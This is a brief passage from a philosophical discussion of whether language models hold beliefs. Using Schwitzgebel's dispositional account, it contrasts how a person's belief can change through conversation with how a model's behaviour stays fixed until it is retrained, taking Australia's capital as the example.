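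The comparison with people is limited because what the student hears from her friend can alter what she says in every later setting, whereas a model's regularities stay fixed until someone trains it again. A model can therefore have a belief about Australia's capital, in Schwitzgebel's reduced sense, that a user alone can't permanently change, even if the user gets it to say "Sydney" for the rest of a conversation.
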